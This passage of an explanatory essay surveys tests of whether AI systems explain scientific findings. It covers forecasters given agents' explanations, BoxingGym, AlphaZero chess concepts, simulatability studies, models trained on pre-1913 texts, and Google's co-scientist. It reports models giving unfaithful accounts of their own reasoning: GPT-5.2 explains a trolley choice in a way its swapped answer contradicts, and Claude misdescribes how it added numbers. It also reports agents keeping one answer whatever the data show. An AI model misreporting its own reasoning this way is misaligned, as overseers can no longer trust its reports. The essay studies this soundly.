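Human scientists also cling to hypotheses. The International Association for the Study of Pain describes a 2004 study that recorded conversations among molecular biologists. When a finding conflicted with their expectations, the biologists tried to explain it away about nine times in ten, usually by blaming the method. This figure is not comparable with the 26 per cent for agents, which is a share of all records, including those without a conflict.

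Blaming the method for an unexpected result is often sensible. According to Times Higher Education, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar found that more than half of the experiments discussed in his laboratory recordings gave unexpected results. A scientist who gave up a hypothesis after every such result would rarely keep any. Dunbar also rejected the idea that a single result can make scientists revise their thinking.

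The human record therefore undermines the claim that scientists routinely abandon a hypothesis once the evidence turns against it, but it does not justify an agent giving the same answer whatever the data contain. Ríos-García and colleagues add that human scientists face peer review, replication and risk to their reputations, so others can correct a hypothesis that its author will not give up. The agents in these experiments submitted their answers without these checks.

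## Experiments that hand the explanation to someone else

A reader may find an agent's explanation convincing only because it is well written. A more objective test is to give the explanation to a person or another model and measure what they can do with it. If the explanation contains knowledge, the recipient should predict or perform better with it than without it.

### Predictive credit

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested explanations that an AI agent wrote for planned experiments. The experiments were changes to small machine-learning models, such as adding features or training for longer. The agent explained in advance how a change should affect the model's performance on held-out data. A forecaster, also a language model, then predicted the size of the effect from one of three inputs:

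- Description: the model's current performance and the planned change.
- Matched: the description plus the explanation written for that case.
- Borrowed: the description plus an explanation written for another case.

If R is the average error of the forecasts made from an input, two differences measure what the explanation adds:

gain over the description = R(description) − R(matched)

gain over a borrowed explanation = R(borrowed) − R(matched)

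The comparison with a borrowed explanation is needed because any explanation might help a little, for example by reminding the forecaster of relevant factors. Ning and colleagues call the gain in forecasting "predictive credit". They conclude that an explanation carries information about its particular case only if both differences are positive.

In one case, a model predicted whether a chemical activates a certain receptor in cells. The planned change was to describe each atom's surroundings out to three bonds instead of two. The model's score fell by 0.020, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking of the chemicals gets 1.

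| Input | What the explanation expected | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | – | −0.003 | 0.017 |
| Matched | A loss, because different fragments would get the same code | −0.013 | 0.007 |
| Borrowed | A gain, because the model would see more of the ring structure | +0.001 | 0.021 |

In this case both comparisons favor the explanation, with a gain of 0.010 over the description (0.017 − 0.007) and 0.014 over the borrowed explanation.

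Across 336 cases, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that explanations made forecasts more accurate on average than the description alone. For the 72 cases about chemicals, the average error was 0.02056 with the description, 0.02041 with the matched explanation and 0.02023 with a borrowed one. When another model from the same family made forecasts from the same explanations, the matched explanation raised the error from 0.01823 to 0.02020.

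The most favourable result came from 120 cases in an artificial environment. On one of two measures, forecasts made with the matched explanation had an average error of 0.191, compared with 0.241 for borrowed explanations, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the error with the description alone was 0.227, and chance could explain its difference from 0.191. The borrowed explanations in this set were about a different kind of change, so they may simply have misled the forecaster.

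### Forecasts that agree without being right

The explanations did make the forecaster more consistent. Ning and colleagues asked for two independent forecasts of every case and measured the gap between them, which they call drift. For the chemicals, drift fell by 64.5 per cent with the matched explanation and by 59.1 per cent with a borrowed one. Since even a borrowed explanation reduced drift, someone who checks a forecast by asking for it twice could mistake consistency for a sign of accuracy.

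The likely cause is that each explanation included a predicted range for the result, and both forecasts could settle near that range whether or not it was correct. In a follow-up, the predicted numbers alone reduced drift by about 40 per cent. Ning and colleagues also kept the numbers fixed and swapped only the text about the mechanism. Forecasts made with the swapped text had about 3 per cent less error than forecasts made with the matched text, a difference well within what chance would produce.

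### Why no gain in accuracy appeared

To check whether the forecaster could use explanations at all, the researchers wrote their own for 40 new cases. The relationship between the inputs and the answer was linear in half of the cases and curved in the other half. The planned change was to add squared terms and similar features, which raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points in the curved cases and lowered it by 1.1 in the linear ones. The forecaster's average error was 6.4 points with the description, 3.8 with a note that stated the true relationship and 8.2 with a note that stated the wrong one. So the forecaster can use an explanation that identifies a strong cause, though it might still miss a subtle one.

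The researchers' notes had an advantage, however, because they contained a fact that the description left out. The agent had seen little or nothing that the forecaster had not, and in the main experiments the same model was both agent and forecaster. The agent's explanations could therefore add only reasoning that the forecaster might have done by itself.

That reasoning was also poor, so a recipient had little to gain from the explanations. In the artificial environment, 111 explanations included a prediction about whether the change would help, and 109 of those predictions were that it would. The predictions were right 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for always predicting an improvement. For the chemicals, the numbers in the explanations had an average error of 0.0213, slightly worse than that of the forecasts from the description alone.

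The small effects made any benefit harder to detect. For the chemicals, the borrowed explanation came from a case with the same biological test and planned change, differing only in the random seed. The results of two such cases typically differed by 0.014, less than the average forecasting error, so a borrowed explanation was often nearly right for the case being forecast. In a third set of 144 cases, drawn from public data, predicting no change every time would have done about as well as the forecaster did with the description. The forecaster often received no explanation in that set, because the software that converted explanations to a standard form returned nothing for 78 of the 144. Giving another forecaster the full text of all 144 explanations still produced no detectable gain.

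The null result probably arose mainly because the explanations were weak, since the forecaster responded strongly to good ones. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, as the 95 per cent interval for the chemicals runs from a 13 per cent increase in error to a 15 per cent reduction. A better test would let the explainer run experiments that the forecaster never sees.

### A novice who has not seen the experiments

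*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from ten simulated environments in fields such as ecology, medicine and psychology. A "scientist" model chooses ten experiments, observes the results and writes a short explanation. A "novice" model, always GPT-4o, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without running any experiments.

The table gives errors for five of the environments when GPT-4o was also the scientist. Zero is the error from always predicting the average outcome, and lower numbers are better.

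| Environment | Scientist before experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a falcon population over time | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Spread of an infection | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Numbers of predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Students' answers to exam questions | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Moral choices about self-driving cars | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

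The same model played both parts, so the scientist's error before any experiments roughly indicates how the novice would do without an explanation. By that standard, the explanations for the falcons and the infection conveyed everything useful the scientist had learned. The explanation for predators and prey conveyed about half, and the one for exam answers conveyed nothing. In the moral choices, the novice did worse than the scientist had before experimenting.

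The success with the falcons is weak evidence of explanation, because that environment has no mechanism to explain. The simulator draws the number of falcons from a curve. If t is the time, the logarithm of the expected number is

α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃t³

where α and the βs are constants. The formula has no terms for births, deaths or food. A novice who receives a good description of this curve can predict the population accurately but has received only a fitted regularity. The environment with predators and prey does contain a mechanism, in which prey multiply and predators eat them, and much less got through there. To test for an explanation, the novice should also have to predict the results of interventions that the scientist never tried, such as removing half the predators.

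These figures are averages of only five runs, and some vary widely. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reused the benchmark, reports that the novice test "gave very high variance results". Gandhi and colleagues also did not test the novice with an explanation borrowed from another environment, so a low error could partly reflect general advice that would help in any environment. Models newer than GPT-4o may be better at both writing and using explanations. Among the open models the researchers tested, those with 32 billion parameters generally wrote more useful explanations than those with 7 billion.

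### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. It doesn't produce explanations in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in its network that people could learn.

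They compared the network's activations along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines it had considered. A candidate concept was a weighted sum of activations that stayed higher along the preferred line, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, and if it fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. The weaker version learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This comparison is similar to the one with borrowed explanations.

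Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
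|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and this pattern of rises and falls then implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than they suggest.

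The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied lines from unrelated concepts, so it could not show whether AlphaZero's play taught the players the particular concepts or only prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players this strong already look for unusual moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

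This is a good explanation of the bishop move because it identifies what would have happened otherwise, but people put it into words. AlphaZero supplied examples and calculations, and the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common. If they can now see the point of such moves without calculating every line, they have gained something like the skill that de Regt calls understanding. The result does not show that AlphaZero can explain its play.

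Some lessons failed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a player who rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

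### Predicting a model's own answers

Recipients can also test self-explanations by trying to predict the system's answers instead of events in the world. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its answers.

A self-explanation may help the observer simply by giving away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this leakage. In one example, a model had to choose what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. Its explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer who reads this can pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning anything about how the model chose.

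Testers can't just discard leaking explanations, because few would remain. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one data set and 97 per cent in another. They instead had an observer, itself a language model, predict each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer can get the answer from it without seeing the question. The gain is the increase in the observer's accuracy when it sees the explanation as well as the question, and the adjusted score is

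½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, while the other ten lower it from 60 to 50. The average gain across all 100 is 30.5 percentage points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 12.5. The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it, because the leaking explanations still have half the weight.

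*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a different question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation can't directly give away the answer about penguins, because the model has not yet answered that question.

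GPT-4, for example, said that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then said that it would not be hard to find pork belly there. When observers could infer from an explanation how the model would answer a new yes-or-no question, they were right about 80 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 83 to 38 per cent when Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, so the test can detect bad self-explanations. Explanations that people rated as more correct and coherent did not lead to better predictions.

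*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this approach to 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Harry Mayne and colleagues asked each model to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, usually another real record that differed in at most two features. If A is the observers' accuracy, the score is

(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

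which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, after subtracting any new mistakes it causes. An increase from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, scores one third. Across the 18 models, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

The researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations scored between 28 and 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own. The models' own did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But a borrowed explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, possibly because different models judge these cases by similar criteria. If so, the borrowed explanation was largely correct about the original model too.

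Between 5 and 15 per cent of self-explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Some other errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model, an observer who always predicted its most common answer would have scored 78 per cent, but its self-explanations scored 36 per cent.

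Even a perfect score would show only that observers can predict the model, not that the model is right about what causes heart disease.

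## Rediscovery from old texts and new scientific findings

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as an effect of curved space and time. Current language models can recite it. To test whether a model could have come up with the theory, researchers can train one only on texts that predate it. They can also examine what AI systems have contributed to questions whose answers nobody had published. Both methods are meant to keep the finished answer out of the training data, but most of its parts may still be there.

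### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang Jiaxin 张佳欣, 2026) describes the proposal and summarises a *Nature* report on the first attempts.

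Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had proposed a test of this kind a year before Hassabis did. They later worked out a procedure with other researchers:

- Developers submit the system's design and training method.
- A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it.
- Testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to the clues that later proved decisive.
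- The system can ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. Formal equivalence is too weak a standard for some discoveries. Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, includes this equation:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

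Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is the time of the same event for another observer moving at speed v relative to the first, and c is the speed of light. The equation implies that a clock moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light records 8 years while clocks at rest record 10. Hendrik Lorentz had already published an equivalent equation in 1904. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) notes that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré called t′ a fictitious time, whereas Einstein took it to be time itself.

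A model trained on everything before 1905 could therefore copy the equation from Lorentz without having Einstein's explanation. The judges would also need to check how the model derived the equation. Einstein derived it from the postulates that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light has the same speed for all of them.

### What GPT-1900 answered

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on texts from before 1900. It has about 3.3 billion parameters. According to Zhang Jiaxin's summary, Hla gave it descriptions of physical phenomena and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

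One of the phenomena was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light of frequency f arrives in packets of energy hf, where h is a constant. If an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, the most energy it can have left is

K = hf − W

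For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of blue light carries about 2.8 electronvolts, so electrons escape with up to 0.5 electronvolts of energy. A packet of red light carries only about 1.9 electronvolts, so red light releases no electrons, however bright it is.

GPT-1900 suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Zhang Jiaxin describes this as close to the idea of light quanta, but only a reader who already knows Einstein's answer would see the resemblance. The suggestion does not relate a pulse's energy to the colour of the light, so it predicts no difference between red and blue light. Most of the model's other answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books.

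Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Someone in a closed lift cannot tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein reasoned that gravity must therefore bend light, because a beam crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to its walls. This insight was the starting point of general relativity. Because the prompt supplied it, even a good answer would have shown only that the model could draw consequences from it, which is a much smaller achievement than having the idea.

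The photoelectric question has a similar problem. Philipp Lenard showed in 1902 that the brightness of light does not affect the energy of each electron it ejects. A model trained only on texts written before 1900 can learn this only from its prompt, and whoever writes the prompt knows which of the period's many puzzling observations turned out to matter.

### Leaks from later years

Researchers often get old books as modern scans, which can include later material. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists library stamps, catalogue entries, editors' notes and web addresses among the sources of contamination. One earlier model, supposedly limited to texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes output "Digitized by Google". According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base version of GPT-1900 was trained on some data from after 1900.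 Hla also trained a stricter version.

Talkie-1930 is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie*, its developers' announcement, says they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Yet it could name the American president of 1936, and Zhang Jiaxin reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s. Talkie could not take Hassabis's version of the test in any case, because general relativity was already fifteen years old in 1930. Its developers hoped to see whether it could anticipate later discoveries.

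Luo and colleagues took more precautions with their own model, TypewriterLM, whose training texts end in 1913. Later knowledge can also leak in during the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they often use answers that a modern model wrote. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents and allowed only words that appeared in the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the". However, a modern Claude model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for later knowledge.

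They then measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model assigns a description the probability p, its surprise per byte of text is

−log₂(p) / number of bytes

Models trained on old texts assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level. This suggests the cutoffs mostly worked. But these results are averages over many events, so a single leaked page about curved space could spoil a test on general relativity without visibly changing them.

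Hla's model card also lists a final stage called "discovery RL". In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring reflects what physicists found after 1900, it can steer the model towards their theories even when all its training texts are old.

### What a small model's failure can show

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

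| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, because the questions use modern language and some may concern later science. Still, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. We wouldn't expect a student with those results to discover quantum mechanics, so the model's failure to do so is almost no evidence of what a stronger model could do.

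Making these models much stronger is difficult because there is little old text to train on. After cleaning, Luo and colleagues had about 54 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. Nearly 98 per cent of those 54 billion tokens came from one collection of library books, and only 0.13 per cent from the Royal Society's scientific papers. The texts are also in English, while Einstein published in German and the main account of the geometry he needed was in French.

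A control experiment would make a failure easier to interpret. Researchers could train a second model of the same size on the same old texts plus the papers and textbooks on general relativity, then ask it to explain the theory and apply it to new cases. If this model also fails, the first model was probably too weak for its failure to be informative. Even a strong model's failure would be hard to interpret, because thousands of physicists had access to the same literature in 1911 and nearly all of them failed too.

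*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the shortage of old text by testing modern models, which are much stronger than models trained only on old text. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the specialist terms and asks models to work out the solutions. But these models were trained on text that includes the solutions, so a model may recognise the problem despite the new wording. Success is therefore weaker evidence of discovery than it would be for a model that had not been trained on the answer.

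### Whether language models lack the leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that scale is not the main obstacle. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when astronomers calculate an orbit from Newton's law. Induction infers a rule from many cases, as Kepler did. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and soon found Neptune.

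According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known kinds of explanation, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis, but thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet described in words.

General relativity is the main example, because hardly any data showed a need for it. Newton's theory had one known failure, which was that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts. That is about one part in 12.5 million of the angle Mercury covers in its roughly 415 orbits over that time. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy to another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. The bending of light in Einstein's lift was also too small to measure. Across a lift three metres wide, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

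Zahavy concludes that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory. Adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan would have been the easier repair. This is a strong argument against relying on prediction error alone, and it agrees with the results from networks trained on orbits.

Newton's theory of gravity also had problems besides prediction error. In the theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a modern system could plausibly detect this kind of contradiction by searching the literature. Newton's theory also uses mass in two roles, as resistance to acceleration and as response to gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion, but the theory does not explain why. A system that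 looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors could have investigated this one.

Zahavy also concedes that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. Such a model might even have saved Einstein time. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Correcting the mistake took about two years.

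The remaining part of the leap is the choice of starting principles. Zahavy thinks that Einstein made this choice by imagining physical experiences such as falling, and that a machine would need a physically consistent simulation of the world to do the same. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) replies that if AI scientists succeed, their success will suggest that sophisticated scientific reasoning can develop mainly from language. This claim is conditional, but whether AI scientists succeed is the right kind of evidence, because a machine might reach a principle in a different way than Einstein did.

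Shalyt and colleagues instead base their argument on past discoveries in physics, which they divide into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two, such as protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but none of new frameworks. Their human examples of frameworks include calculus and general relativity. *Quo Vadis?* (August 2026) similarly found no AI discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in science.

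The blank space is weak evidence that AI systems can't produce such frameworks. People have produced few in the three and a half centuries since Newton, and systems that can do research-level mathematics are very recent. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend partly to incentives, because most of the best-known systems were built to predict.

The best evidence that AI systems can make conceptual leaps comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues, considers this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. He adds that it also combined ideas already in the literature, unlike Einstein. AI systems have since proved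 much more famous results. A new abstraction in a proof counts against the claim that language models can only reuse descriptions they have read, though it is not a new principle of physics.

### Findings that came after the training data

Researchers can also test models on results published after the models' training ended. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) did this in materials science and gene regulation. A model scored only if its output exactly matched the one in the later data.

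The paper links success to the share of "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from a statistical rule for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 species appear only once in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. The researchers trained models on data sets with different shares of monofacts and identified the share as a key factor in how much the models could discover.

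Leaks are much less worrying here than with old books, but the test does not require an explanation. A model can name a new material correctly because the material resembles known ones, which would be a fitted prediction. To test for explanation, researchers need a case in which a system proposes a mechanism.

### How bacterial islands spread between species

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. They describe the result in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025).

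Penadés and colleagues had found nearly identical phage-inducible islands in different species of bacteria, and asked the co-scientist how that could happen. Phage-inducible islands are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and a tail usually fits only certain bacteria. The islands they had found belong to a family that makes its own heads but takes its tails from phages.

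Within two days it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands' heads can join the tails of many different phages, which would let the islands enter many different bacteria. The researchers had reached the same conclusion after years of work.

This is an explanation by the standards of both mechanists and Woodward. It names the parts and what they do, and it predicts the results of interventions. If an experimenter mixes an island's heads with tails that fit another species, the island should enter that species, and it should not enter without suitable tails. Laboratory experiments had supported the mechanism before the co-scientist proposed it. They are good evidence that the hypothesis is true, but they don't show how much of it the system contributed.

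Michael Le Page pointed out in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that Penadés and colleagues had given the co-scientist their 2023 paper, whose title already said that these islands steal phage tails to spread. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

If an island borrows tails, and tails determine which species it can enter, then borrowing a wider range of tails would explain why it turns up in several species. This remaining step looks small, but the researchers did not take it straight away after their 2023 paper. They had assumed that an island could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, and later found that its heads could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Le Page suggested that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back.

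If so, the co-scientist made a useful connection but may not have had a reason to reject the assumption. Researchers could test this by running the system many times with and without the 2023 paper and recording how often the tail hypothesis comes first. They could also give the same documents to biologists who do not know the answer. Without such comparisons, the case shows that a system can propose a correct mechanism from scattered findings, but not that it can do so reliably, as explanatory capability requires.

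People also chose the question and knew that it had an answer, which is common in recent work. Anthropic (2026) discusses a formula that an OpenAI model found for a quantity physicists use to describe particle interactions. According to Anthropic, people identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised the expressions. Anthropic leaves open how far this division of labour extends to problems with less algebraic structure.

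### Well-defined problems

Current models are very good at solving problems that people have stated precisely. Zahavy notes that several language models reached gold-medal level in 2025 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that other systems produced verified solutions to open research questions.

In physics, some low scores have come from faults in the tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 model answers that six tests had counted as wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as high as 94 per cent.

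Zahavy concedes that models can deduce, and the solutions to open questions are the strongest evidence of this, because a model cannot recall an answer that nobody had found. But people had already chosen the questions and decided what would count as an answer. The co-scientist had much more freedom because it had to propose what was happening in the bacteria, but this is a single case, and people dispute how much help it had. None of these results shows whether a system can find a problem worth explaining.

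### The quantum gravity test

Deutsch considers the choice of problem essential. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him to suppose that a future model, which Altman called GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so, including why it had chosen that problem. Altman asked whether Deutsch would then accept that the model was generally intelligent. Deutsch said he would, and Altman agreed to take this as the test.

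Quantum gravity is the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics. Deutsch wants the story because Einstein did more than produce the right equations. Einstein saw a problem in theories that most physicists found satisfactory, and had reasons for trying to solve it. In Deutsch's view, a system that produced the equations without a problem of its own would not have done the same thing.

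Altman's example only partly tests whether a model can identify problems worth solving, because physicists have been working on quantum gravity since the 1930s. A model told to work on quantum gravity has not found that problem itself, though it would still have to decide which smaller puzzles matter, as Einstein did when he judged that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass needed an explanation. Asking a model to work on physics in general, without naming quantum gravity, would test that judgement better.

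Checking the theory would also be difficult. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies nearly a thousand trillion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. Unless the theory made a prediction that was easier to test, they would have to judge it largely by its consistency, by how much it unifies and by whether it is hard to vary.

The model's account of how it reached the theory needs a separate check, because a model's explanation of its own work may be wrong. Claude plausibly described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had used another method. Similarly, a model trained on many scientists' memoirs could describe a convincing path to quantum gravity that it never took. Records made during the work, including the problems the model considered and dropped, would be better evidence than an account given afterwards. Researchers could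 then restart the model from an earlier point, remove the puzzle that supposedly led it to the theory, and see whether it still took the same path.

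## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

During 2026, AI systems proved several famous theorems, and computers checked every step of many of the proofs. A proof rules out exceptions, which a prediction fitted to known cases can't do. For example, the logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to x, gives an overestimate in every case anyone has checked. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between overestimating and underestimating infinitely often as x grows. But a proof can show that a theorem holds without showing why.

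### Two proofs of one formula

The sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction first checks this for n = 1. It then shows that if the formula is right for one number, it is right for the next:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

In another proof, you write the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so the two rows total n(n + 1), and each row totals half of that.

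The induction and pairing proofs are equally certain, but somebody has to guess the formula before using induction. The pairing produces the formula and gives a reason for it: the lower row falls by 1 whenever the upper row rises by 1.

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains if it depends on a property that characterises its subject, and if changing that property while keeping the proof's idea gives a new theorem. Pairing, which sums a list by writing it above its reverse and adding each column, depends on even spacing. For 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, every column adds up to 22, so the sum is 5 × 22/2 = 55. For the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17, and the method fails. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs that seem explanatory don't fit Steiner's pattern.

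Kitcher holds that a proof explains if its pattern of argument helps to unify mathematics. Induction is an awkward case for this view because it is a single pattern that covers a vast number of theorems.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by mathematical induction generally do not explain. If a proof that starts from 1 explained why a formula holds for 5, then a proof that starts from 5 and works up and down would explain why it holds for 1. But two facts cannot explain each other. Critics reply that the two proofs are not equally explanatory, because the whole numbers start at 1.

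In Lange's own account, a proof explains by tracing a striking feature of the result to a similar feature of the set-up. One of his examples uses a calculator's keypad. Take any row, column or main diagonal of the digits 1 to 9, and type it forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 951159. All 16 numbers made this way are multiples of 37. Dividing each of them by 37 proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. However, the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so the number is

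1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 is 33 × 37. The even spacing of the digits explains all 16 cases at once.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In his early papers, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he conveyed little of the thinking behind them. He later gave this as one reason why other mathematicians left that area.

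### The Riemann hypothesis

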